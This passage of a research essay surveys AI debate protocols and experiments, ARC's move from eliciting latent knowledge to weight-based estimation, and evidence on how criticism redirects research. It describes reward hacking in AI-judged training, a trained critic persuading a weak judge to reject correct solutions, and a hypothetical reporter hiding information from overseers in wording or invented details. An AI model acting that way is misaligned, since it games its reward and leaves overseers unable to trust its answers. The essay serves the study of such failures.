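The person makes only one judgment, even if the review takes a million steps. But Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person can judge, and a trained model may not work in steps like that. It may have learned a shortcut from its training data, while the version of its reasoning that a person could follow is about as long as the data itself. Dai had made a similar point about translation, and Christiano about intermediate results that are too large to memorise or recompute.

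One remedy is to write out the short version and expand only the step in dispute. Suppose the model needs 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A two-stage debate then needs about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But obfuscated arguments become a problem again, because Bob may not know which of the 1,000 steps to expand.

The post considers letting Bob give Alice a related problem whose answer he secretly knows, to test whether she can solve problems of that kind. This works in some cases and fails in others.

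### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the mistake.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and bets on whether it is too high or too low.
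4. She splits that subclaim in the same way, and they continue until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge.

The stakes grow by a factor r in every round, where r is greater than 2. If r is 10, for example, the stakes are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. One win at 1,000 outweighs everything at stake in the earlier rounds, which comes to 111. This holds in general because

1 + r + … + r^(k−1) = (r^k − 1)/(r − 1) < r^k.

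If Alice is honest, Bob can lie about her main claim and keep lying about the subclaims she picks. But eventually, either he gives a roughly truthful answer or the debate reaches the human judge. Alice wins that round, which is worth more than all the earlier rounds combined.

Now suppose Alice is lying, and one of the 1,024 parts of her obfuscated argument is false. Bob no longer has to guess which part to challenge, because he can give every part a probability of 1,023/1,024. He still doesn't know which part is false, but Alice can't tell which of his probabilities are too high or too low either, so her bets earn her about nothing on average.

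In a real argument, Bob wouldn't know the right odds in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that he can find good enough estimates with computing power comparable to Alice's. He repeatedly simulates her play and adjusts his estimates until she can no longer exploit them. Similarly, a programmer might say that a colleague's huge, tangled function almost certainly has bugs without being able to point to one.

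But Bob can use the same trick against an honest player. If Alice offers a correct proof with 1,024 steps, Bob can give each step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being correct. Each probability is off by less than a thousandth, so Alice can gain almost nothing by betting against him on any one step. Yet if the steps could fail independently, his probabilities would imply only a 37% chance that the whole proof is correct.

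So the guarantee for honest players assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Suppose Alice has three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to be true. If her conclusion needs all three, its probability is 0.9³, or about 73%. Lowering each estimate by one percentage point lowers that probability by about 2.4 points, so the error grows. If any two of the three are enough, the conclusion is about 97% likely, and the same change lowers its probability by only about 0.6 points, so the error shrinks and the argument is stable.

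Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but nobody knows how many important questions are like that. One reader gave "Is the largest human a man?" as an example of a question that isn't. The answer changes from almost certainly yes to almost certainly no if the chance that a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman drops from slightly above 50% to slightly below.

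The players must also be well matched. In the comments on the post announcing the protocol, Irving wrote that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar and Bob can see her reasoning or her context. A different or stronger Alice could hide things, so the method needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Christiano's idea of universality is much the same requirement, applied to an overseer. An easy way to try to meet it in debate is to have one model play both sides.

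### How much did the proof settle?

One commenter, apparently Barnes, was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The commenter's reasoning was that stopping liars from benefiting had never been the hard part, because a judge can ignore any argument that might be obfuscated, though this means ignoring some honest ones too. The commenter didn't think the new rules solved the problem in the original report's examples.

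A defender of the paper replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised the problem was only about honest players. If so, the result should change their minds.

Both could be right, since they judged the result by different standards. Someone who wants a debate that doesn't reward lying has good reason to be encouraged. But Christiano also wanted a safe method to be competitive, and a debate that can't confirm much of what a model correctly believes will lose to a method that uses those beliefs directly. The first commenter made the related point that even a protocol that could recognise large honest arguments "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because a model may know things that can't be supported by any argument people can understand.

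They agreed more about what to do next. The first commenter wanted experiments with well-trained human judges and a demanding standard, such as judges reaching the right answer very reliably, rather than just doing significantly better than without a debate. Irving agreed, and said that experiments since the original report had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

### Does training find the honest strategy?

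The proofs describe what happens when both players play well, but training may not produce players that do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the prover-estimator rules on questions about long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory, but the training still failed. They argued that the models' size wasn't the only reason, because the way language models learn doesn't fit the assumptions behind the proofs.

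Most earlier experiments with language models tested whether a judge who reads a debate gives more accurate answers, but didn't train the debaters. They usually used reading questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. In the first of these studies, short debates between people didn't help significantly. Later studies found that debate helped when skilled people debated or when only the debaters had the text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

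In 2023, Anthropic researchers asked whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for this kind of work. Their framework let a debate end undecided if neither side made a complete case, so the judge wouldn't have to pick a winner because of an obfuscated argument. This protects the judge in the way the commenter later described, with the same disadvantage for honest debaters who have long arguments.

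*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, an AI judge in an earlier comparison had believed a single AI adviser about 90% of the time, which made debate look better than it should have. The researchers then trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate still did better.

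But hiding a passage from a judge is a poor way to simulate a gap in ability. A debater can settle a dispute about the passage by quoting the right sentence, but no quotation can supply the experience that makes an argument look wrong to a physicist. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the difficulty that led Barnes to stop working on debate.

In 2026 researchers began using debate to provide the reward in training, as originally proposed. In July, Wells and colleagues described training models on competition mathematics problems. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. For comparison, they also trained one model that faced the judge without a critic and another that was rewarded directly for correct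 answers.

The proposed solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, the two forms of debate gave results between those of the two comparison methods, as the researchers had predicted. With a stronger judge, which could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, the methods' results were hard to distinguish. These results came from a single random seed, and the researchers presented them as an illustration.

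In the longer form of debate, the weak judge's verdicts also became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because the critic had learned to persuade it to reject correct solutions. The solutions still kept improving, perhaps because better ones were slightly more likely to be accepted despite unfair criticism.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported a more encouraging result from Google DeepMind. Its co-authors include Rohin Shah, who had questioned Christiano in 2021 about his change of direction. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

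Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They asked the judge for eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob, her critic, received 0.25. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there:

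| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| The AI judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% with the correct answers, so it closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only two percentage points, but the stability probably matters more, because on tasks where nobody has the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for it.

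The result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. In a companion post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledged that the limit might also keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. They didn't mind if Bob lied, because they would discard him after training and keep only Alice's ability to answer. This aim is narrower than the 2018 hope that honesty would be the winning strategy for both players.

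Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether a weak judge gives better reward labels after a debate than after seeing only an answer or hearing from one adviser. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in skill, although success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported that debate helped human judges correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI judges do so. That is a problem for training, which needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

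None of this tests very long arguments. Irving told Reed in June 2026 that models could sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy fell, whereas people can argue for hours. DeepMind's experiment is good evidence that a critic can slow reward hacking on mathematics problems, but it doesn't answer Christiano's question about what happens when a model's knowledge can't be turned into an argument.

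### From hidden knowledge to estimation

Christiano's center took a different route, and its plan changed again. In his 2021 AXRP interview with Filan, Christiano had already said that he wanted a training objective that depended on why a model's answers were consistent, not just on whether they were. A model that only mimicked a human viewer would also say that there is a dog whenever it says that there is barking. In his extreme example, a single connection in the network accounts for the whole relationship between the two answers, so the explanation is very simple.

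This required a precise definition of an explanation. Fully proving a claim about a large network is usually infeasible, so in 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a theory of heuristic arguments. Such arguments give a best guess by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the guess can change as more connections are found.

The center hoped to use such explanations for "mechanistic anomaly detection". In the example of the diamond in the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief fakes the picture, the camera still shows a diamond, but for a different reason. A system with an explanation of the normal case could detect that the explanation no longer applied, even if nobody could translate the model's concepts into human ones.

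By 2026 this plan was mostly on hold. A member of the center, ARC, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the author couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work. The center had moved towards estimating how a network behaves from its weights, instead of running it on sample inputs and assuming it behaves similarly on the rest.

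The post illustrates the difference with the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 540 that score +1 and 460 that score −1, the total is 80. Ordinary sampling estimates the average as 80/1,000, or 0.08. The center's kind of estimator assumes by default that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score is unrelated to another's, so it counts every unchecked number as zero. Its estimate is 80/2³⁰, or less than one ten-millionth.

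This matters for safety because a model might behave well on every test but cause a catastrophe in one case in a billion, which sampling would almost certainly miss. The center hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the model's inner workings and then train the model to reduce that chance.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. It tracks statistics such as averages and spreads from one layer to the next. But it works on average over networks with random weights, and a trained network's weights are far from random. ARC wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, partly because the structure in a finished network might be too well hidden for anyone to find. ARC admits in the post that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and calls continued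 failure to do so "a huge red flag".

The center's own difficulties and successes seem to have redirected its research this time too. Nobody could state the old problem precisely, while a new idea, the Matching Sampling Principle, gave researchers problems they could solve. The principle holds that for any network design, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. An essay on obstacles in the center's agenda appeared before most of this progress, but the post credits the new principle and doesn't say the essay changed anyone's plans. The post is one person's account, so the essay may have had more influence than the post suggests.

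The change also left part of ELK behind. The author thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. That question includes how to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that only makes its user think the world is good, which was the problem in ELK's example of the diamond and the camera.

### Were they using different standards?

Christiano thought that Irving had worried less because he wanted something good enough in practice, while Christiano was asking about the worst case. Irving's work at the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist, partly supports this. In their safety case, Irving, Buhl and others argue that debate could make a system honest most of the time, that further training could keep it so after release, and that developers could use it where a few mistakes do little harm. Under Christiano's worst-case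 method, a system that was honest only most of the time would not have counted as a solution.

Irving may also accept a larger slowdown. He told Reed that developers might be able to use methods two to ten times slower if governments arranged a temporary pause. In 2018 Christiano had called a plan with a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". Their disagreement is partly about politics, since a slow method becomes usable if competitors have to wait.

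By 2026, however, Irving wanted more than "good enough in practice." In June he and colleagues from the institute joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of neural networks, to found a nonprofit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under the name Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution, and it has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Its founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, including proofs that a method becomes safe as training and data increase. They say companies' experiments are unlikely to provide such reasons. They also list heuristic arguments, which the Alignment Research Center studies, among their interests.

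Irving already wanted more than success on current systems when he was at OpenAI. He recalled sketching a disagreement with Dario Amodei on the blackboards there in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalise well as it grew, but Irving doubted that this would hold beyond human ability. His doubt grew later at DeepMind, where a model had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after researchers trained it on poetry.

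The center, meanwhile, has moved somewhat closer to his position. Its recent results hold on average over random networks, and it hopes to turn the hardest cases into average ones. It still wants estimates that stay accurate even when a model is deceptive, so it hasn't given up on worst cases. But the difference in standards is now smaller than Christiano's explanation suggests, and the two groups still work on different methods.

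They may also have disagreed about the facts. In his 2021 Q&A, Christiano said that important questions remained about what people can verify and how "alien" a model's knowledge will be, and that researchers with a more experimental bent tended to be more optimistic about them. Someone who expects most of what a model knows to have some argument behind it will try to improve debate, while someone who expects much of it to have none will look inside the model. Irving's late understanding of obfuscated arguments may also explain part of the difference.

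The evidence by 2021 therefore didn't force anyone to abandon debate or amplification. It did make the original version of debate hard to defend, and those who kept working on it changed it. Irving stopped requiring the honest player to find the flaw, and DeepMind stopped requiring the critic to be honest. Christiano could have made similar repairs, but he chose a different problem because he thought the worst difficulty would remain after every repair. Nothing since has shown that he was wrong. But his center hasn't solved the problem he chose either, and has put its most direct attempt on hold.

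## What does criticism of a whole research agenda usually accomplish?

Knowing how often outside critics redirect researchers in general would make it easier to judge whether they redirected Christiano. The closest systematic evidence covers single papers that someone rebutted or failed to replicate. This evidence mostly shows how readers responded, but the question about amplification and debate is how the authors responded, so it can set expectations but can't settle this case.

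### What happens after a rebuttal

Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington studied seven fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that the seven papers were cited 2,982 times in total, and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. Even if every citation of a rebuttal came from a paper that also cited the original, about nine in ten citations of the originals came from papers that cited no rebuttal.

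Some of those omissions were probably reasonable, because someone who cites an article for one point has little reason to cite a rebuttal of another. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article known for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11% of them mentioned the projection.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, read articles that cited four well-known psychology studies. Many laboratories had together repeated each study, with samples 23 to 211 times larger, and found almost no effect. One of the original studies had reported, from 67 people, that exerting self-control temporarily uses it up. Its citations were 79% favourable before the replication and 77% favourable afterwards, and only about one citing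 article in five mentioned the replication. Citations changed more for a study of whether facial expressions affect emotions. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of articles mentioning the replication rose from 13% to 41%. Across all four cases, 60 articles cited both the original and the replication and still favoured the original, and about half of them gave a reason.

Larger studies disagree about whether citations fall after a failed replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, looked at 95 replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failure cut citations from about 24 a year to 21, or 14%, with the gap widening over time. They calculated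 that detecting the initial drop reliably takes about 100 failed replications, so earlier studies may have been too small. But they compared these papers only with their own earlier citation records, so something else, such as growing doubts about psychology's methods, could have caused the decline.

Critics are much more persuasive when the original authors agree with them. In three experiments, Eriksson and Simpson (*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, 2013) found that belief in an invalidated finding fell sharply when its authors accepted that the new results undermined it, and also when the journal that had published the finding published the failed replication. This suggests that Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments persuaded more people than the same report from an outsider would have. A critic who privately persuades an author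 may therefore have a large effect but get little credit.

Ideas can also fade without anyone refuting them. *Psychology, replication & beyond*, a review of the field's problems, compares psychology to trench warfare, in which researchers mostly abandon a model because they lose interest in it. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) note that later work superseded hundreds of erroneous articles that have never been corrected. HCH seems to have faded as a goal at OpenAI in much the same way.

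### When a leading scientist is gone

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been publishing and matched them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

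After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from matched subfields, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is imprecise. The new papers were unusually influential, and the increase was about 38% among papers in the top 1% by citations.

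The newcomers mostly came from other fields and hadn't been competing with the dead scientist. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the stars had kept newcomers out, but in the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on grant review panels and three had edited journals. The researchers concluded that outsiders had mostly been unwilling to challenge a famous figure. The newcomers brought in new ideas and cited more recent work, but they generally didn't overturn what people in the subfield already believed.

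Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and alignment research was tiny. Their study is also about what other people do once a leader can no longer change direction, whereas Christiano changed direction himself. But their explanation is relevant to Dai's worry that Christiano's approach had attracted little written criticism. If people hesitate to challenge a prominent researcher, a lack of published objections is weak evidence that a plan is sound. Paying people to object may bring out some objections they would otherwise keep to themselves.

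### Paying people to disagree

Christiano's 2018 contest was an early example, and three larger ones followed. In each, the host said something about what it had learned.

In 2022 GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, ran a contest called Change Our Mind for criticism of its cost-effectiveness estimates. It received 49 entries, from which a staff member extracted 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell expected one of the two winning entries to change its estimate for a water chlorination program by very roughly 5 to 10%. The other might change how it handles uncertainty in general, but GiveWell couldn't yet say by how much. It thought the entries might lead it to move some money between programs, but probably not to add or remove a recommended charity.

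The criticism that inspired the contest had a larger expected effect. Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had argued, without being asked, that the long-term benefits of treating children for worms should shrink over time in GiveWell's model. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10 to 30% in response, and thought this would have affected $2 million to $8 million of funding. So the contest doesn't show that invited criticism works better than unsolicited criticism. It may have brought in more or better criticism, though, since GiveWell called the contest its most successful attempt to get criticism from the public.

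None of this really criticized GiveWell's whole agenda, because the contest took its general approach for granted. In the comments on the announcement by GiveWell's Isabel Arjmand, one reader was disappointed not to see more reflection on fundamental objections. The discussion turned to whether health charities prop up bad governments, and whether donors should promote economic growth instead. Another reader replied that everyone already knew the outline of the argument about growth, but that it lacked a specific program and a convincing analysis of its costs and benefits, which a $20,000 prize was far too small to pay for. The same is probably true of alignment, where working out whether a plan rests on a false assumption takes much more effort than saying that it might.

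Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited criticism of its basic outlook. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest asked for considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 submissions and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. When asked how much the winning entries had changed the funder's views, the host said they hadn't collectively moved opinions "a ton", even among the judges. Before the contest, the judges had published the range of their probabilities for human-level AI by 2043, about 10% to 45%. The announcement of the winners didn't include updated figures, which would have shown whether any of the judges had changed their minds.

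The prizes also affected people other than the judges. Most of the winning essays were more sceptical of the danger than the funder was, and one reader was upset because the awards seemed to show that the funder had become less worried. Another feared that people would defer to the winning essays because of who had chosen them. A contest can therefore change what newcomers believe even if its host learns little.

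The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 was slightly different, because it asked for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). But entrants had to challenge the center's claim that the problem was hard. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to overcome every counterexample the center had already published. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people shared $70,000 in the first round. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

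One popular idea among prize entrants was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for instance to work out the internal state of the model that predicts the video. This was meant to favour an honest reporter over one that mimics a human viewer, since an honest reporter's answers contain useful information about that state, while a mimic's might not.

The center replied that a mimic could hide information in its choice of words. It considered this loophole obvious, so entries that failed because of it got only an honourable mention. Other entrants closed the loophole by removing differences in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The center then had to imagine a mimic that hides the information in invented details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It counted this as a new pessimistic assumption about the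 world and awarded prizes to the entries that had made it necessary. The center still thought these proposals failed, but they had made it state more exactly what it was worried about.

The Alignment Research Center said that several contest entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. In the comments, Mark Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three, and said the center would keep trying until it found a fundamental obstacle. One reader objected that demanding a solution for every possible model "locks out the most promising directions". The center later described its paper on heuristic arguments as central to its approach, and it doesn't trace that paper to the contest. The contest may have been more useful for finding people to hire, which was its main purpose,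 than for changing the research.

### Four things a critique can do

These cases suggest that "did the critics change the plan?" is too coarse a question. A critique can have at least four effects, and each leaves different evidence:

| Effect | What would reveal it | Would the authors mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| It shows them a flaw they had missed | Their earlier writing omits the flaw, and their later work responds to it | Probably, if they are candid |
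| It makes them take a known flaw more seriously | Their probabilities or priorities change soon afterwards, but their list of flaws doesn't | Often not, because they remember already knowing about it |
| It forces them to make a vague plan precise | New definitions and assumptions appear in their replies, then in their papers | Sometimes, as thanks for helping them clarify |
| It informs funders and newcomers | Grants, hiring or choices of research topic change | Rarely, because they may never find out |

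*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects 13 statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own findings. The clearest example of a missed flaw is Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine's report that women's preference for attractive makeup rises with their testosterone. A colleague who wanted to use their data for a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine checked for a couple of days, found that the key effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The cause of the change is clear because the error was definite and they admitted it publicly soon after it was noticed.

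Criticism of an agenda rarely goes like this. The people pursuing the agenda usually know the general problem already, and the criticism changes how much they worry about it. GiveWell was unusually open about such a change. It acknowledged that people had raised the winning entry's point about uncertainty before and that it had never fully dealt with the problem, then said the entry had made it more inclined to do so. If GiveWell had written nothing and adopted a new method two years later, an outsider reading the old documents would reasonably have concluded that GiveWell had thought of everything itself.

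People can record influence more carefully. One winner in the ELK contest estimated that without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, they would have been half as likely to have their idea, and suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize. The figure comes from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the winner comes first, Viteri adds half the value of the prize. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because his comment alone would not win a prize. The average is a quarter. Few people track influence this precisely, and even here the estimate of one half was the winner's own guess.

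Criticism can affect funders and newcomers in either direction, which makes these effects easy to overlook. Yudkowsky's critique of amplification also recommended giving Christiano money, so a funder who found it persuasive might have given more. Measuring these effects would require asking funders why they made their grants and young researchers why they chose their topics, preferably soon after they decided.

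### Is it worth telling people what they already know?

Candid authors arguably gain little from outside criticism. They know their own work best, including the doubts they never wrote down. By the time a critic has learned enough to object, they have often considered the objection and several replies to it. The ELK contest fits this pattern, since the center had already thought of most of the approaches people submitted. Christiano, too, had listed six possibly fatal obstacles before anyone entered his 2018 contest. Answering critics also takes time that authors could spend on the problems themselves.

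The other side can accept all of this and still value outside pressure, because people can know about a flaw without working on it. GiveWell had known for a while that one of its calculations for the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed net charity, was badly structured and confusing, and it had drafted a correction months earlier but hadn't published it. Several entrants noticed that something was wrong. None of them identified the exact problem, but GiveWell said that such complaints help it decide what to fix first.

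Criticism might have sped up Christiano's work on the translation problem. He gave his first answer to it around 2016 and published a possible repair about four years later. If someone had made him examine that first answer closely in 2016, he might have reached the later problems a year or two sooner. The gain probably couldn't have been larger, because he spent much of the intervening time on applied work that he thought was valuable anyway.

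But critics can only speed things up if they focus on the right flaw. Suppose a plan has six known obstacles and only one is fatal. A critic who picks one at random will be right one time in six and will otherwise distract from the fatal one. Six critics who each pick a different obstacle won't change the researchers' priorities. To do better, a critic has to show why one obstacle is worse than the others, which means working through the possible repairs. Dai did some of this for translation, and Christiano still thought for a time that he had a way around the problem.

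The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much work critics can do. A critic with a free weekend will probably tell candid authors little they don't know, but one with six months and a salary might finish an argument the authors had put off. The contests paid for essays or proposals, so they are poor evidence of what a salaried critic could achieve.

### How far one program can take us

Few researchers are as open about their plans' flaws as Christiano was. Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which suggested that researchers often lose confidence in their own findings but rarely say so publicly. Other programs might have changed direction for the same reasons, but if their researchers kept quiet about the flaws, there would be almost nothing to study.

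His candour could bias the comparison in either direction. Authors who look hard for flaws will find more of them before outsiders do, which makes outsiders seem less important than they usually are. But such authors are also more likely to listen to critics and thank them, which could make outsiders seem more important. We can't tell from one case which bias is larger. When authors are defensive, outside critics may be the only people who describe a plan's flaws in public, and they may influence its readers without persuading its authors.

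The collection of statements from psychologists can't fill this gap, because Rohrer and colleagues accepted statements only from authors who took responsibility for a theoretical or methodological mistake. They turned away people who had lost confidence because others had failed to replicate their work. This rule suited a project about self-correction, but it excluded many of the cases in which outsiders would have mattered most.

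A better test would start before the criticism arrives. Researchers with different plans could write down the flaws they know of, how likely each is to be fatal, and what they intend to work on next. They could do this again after reading their critics, and someone could check a year later what they had worked on. Open Philanthropy came fairly close to this by publishing its judges' probabilities before its contest, but nobody did it for amplification or debate.
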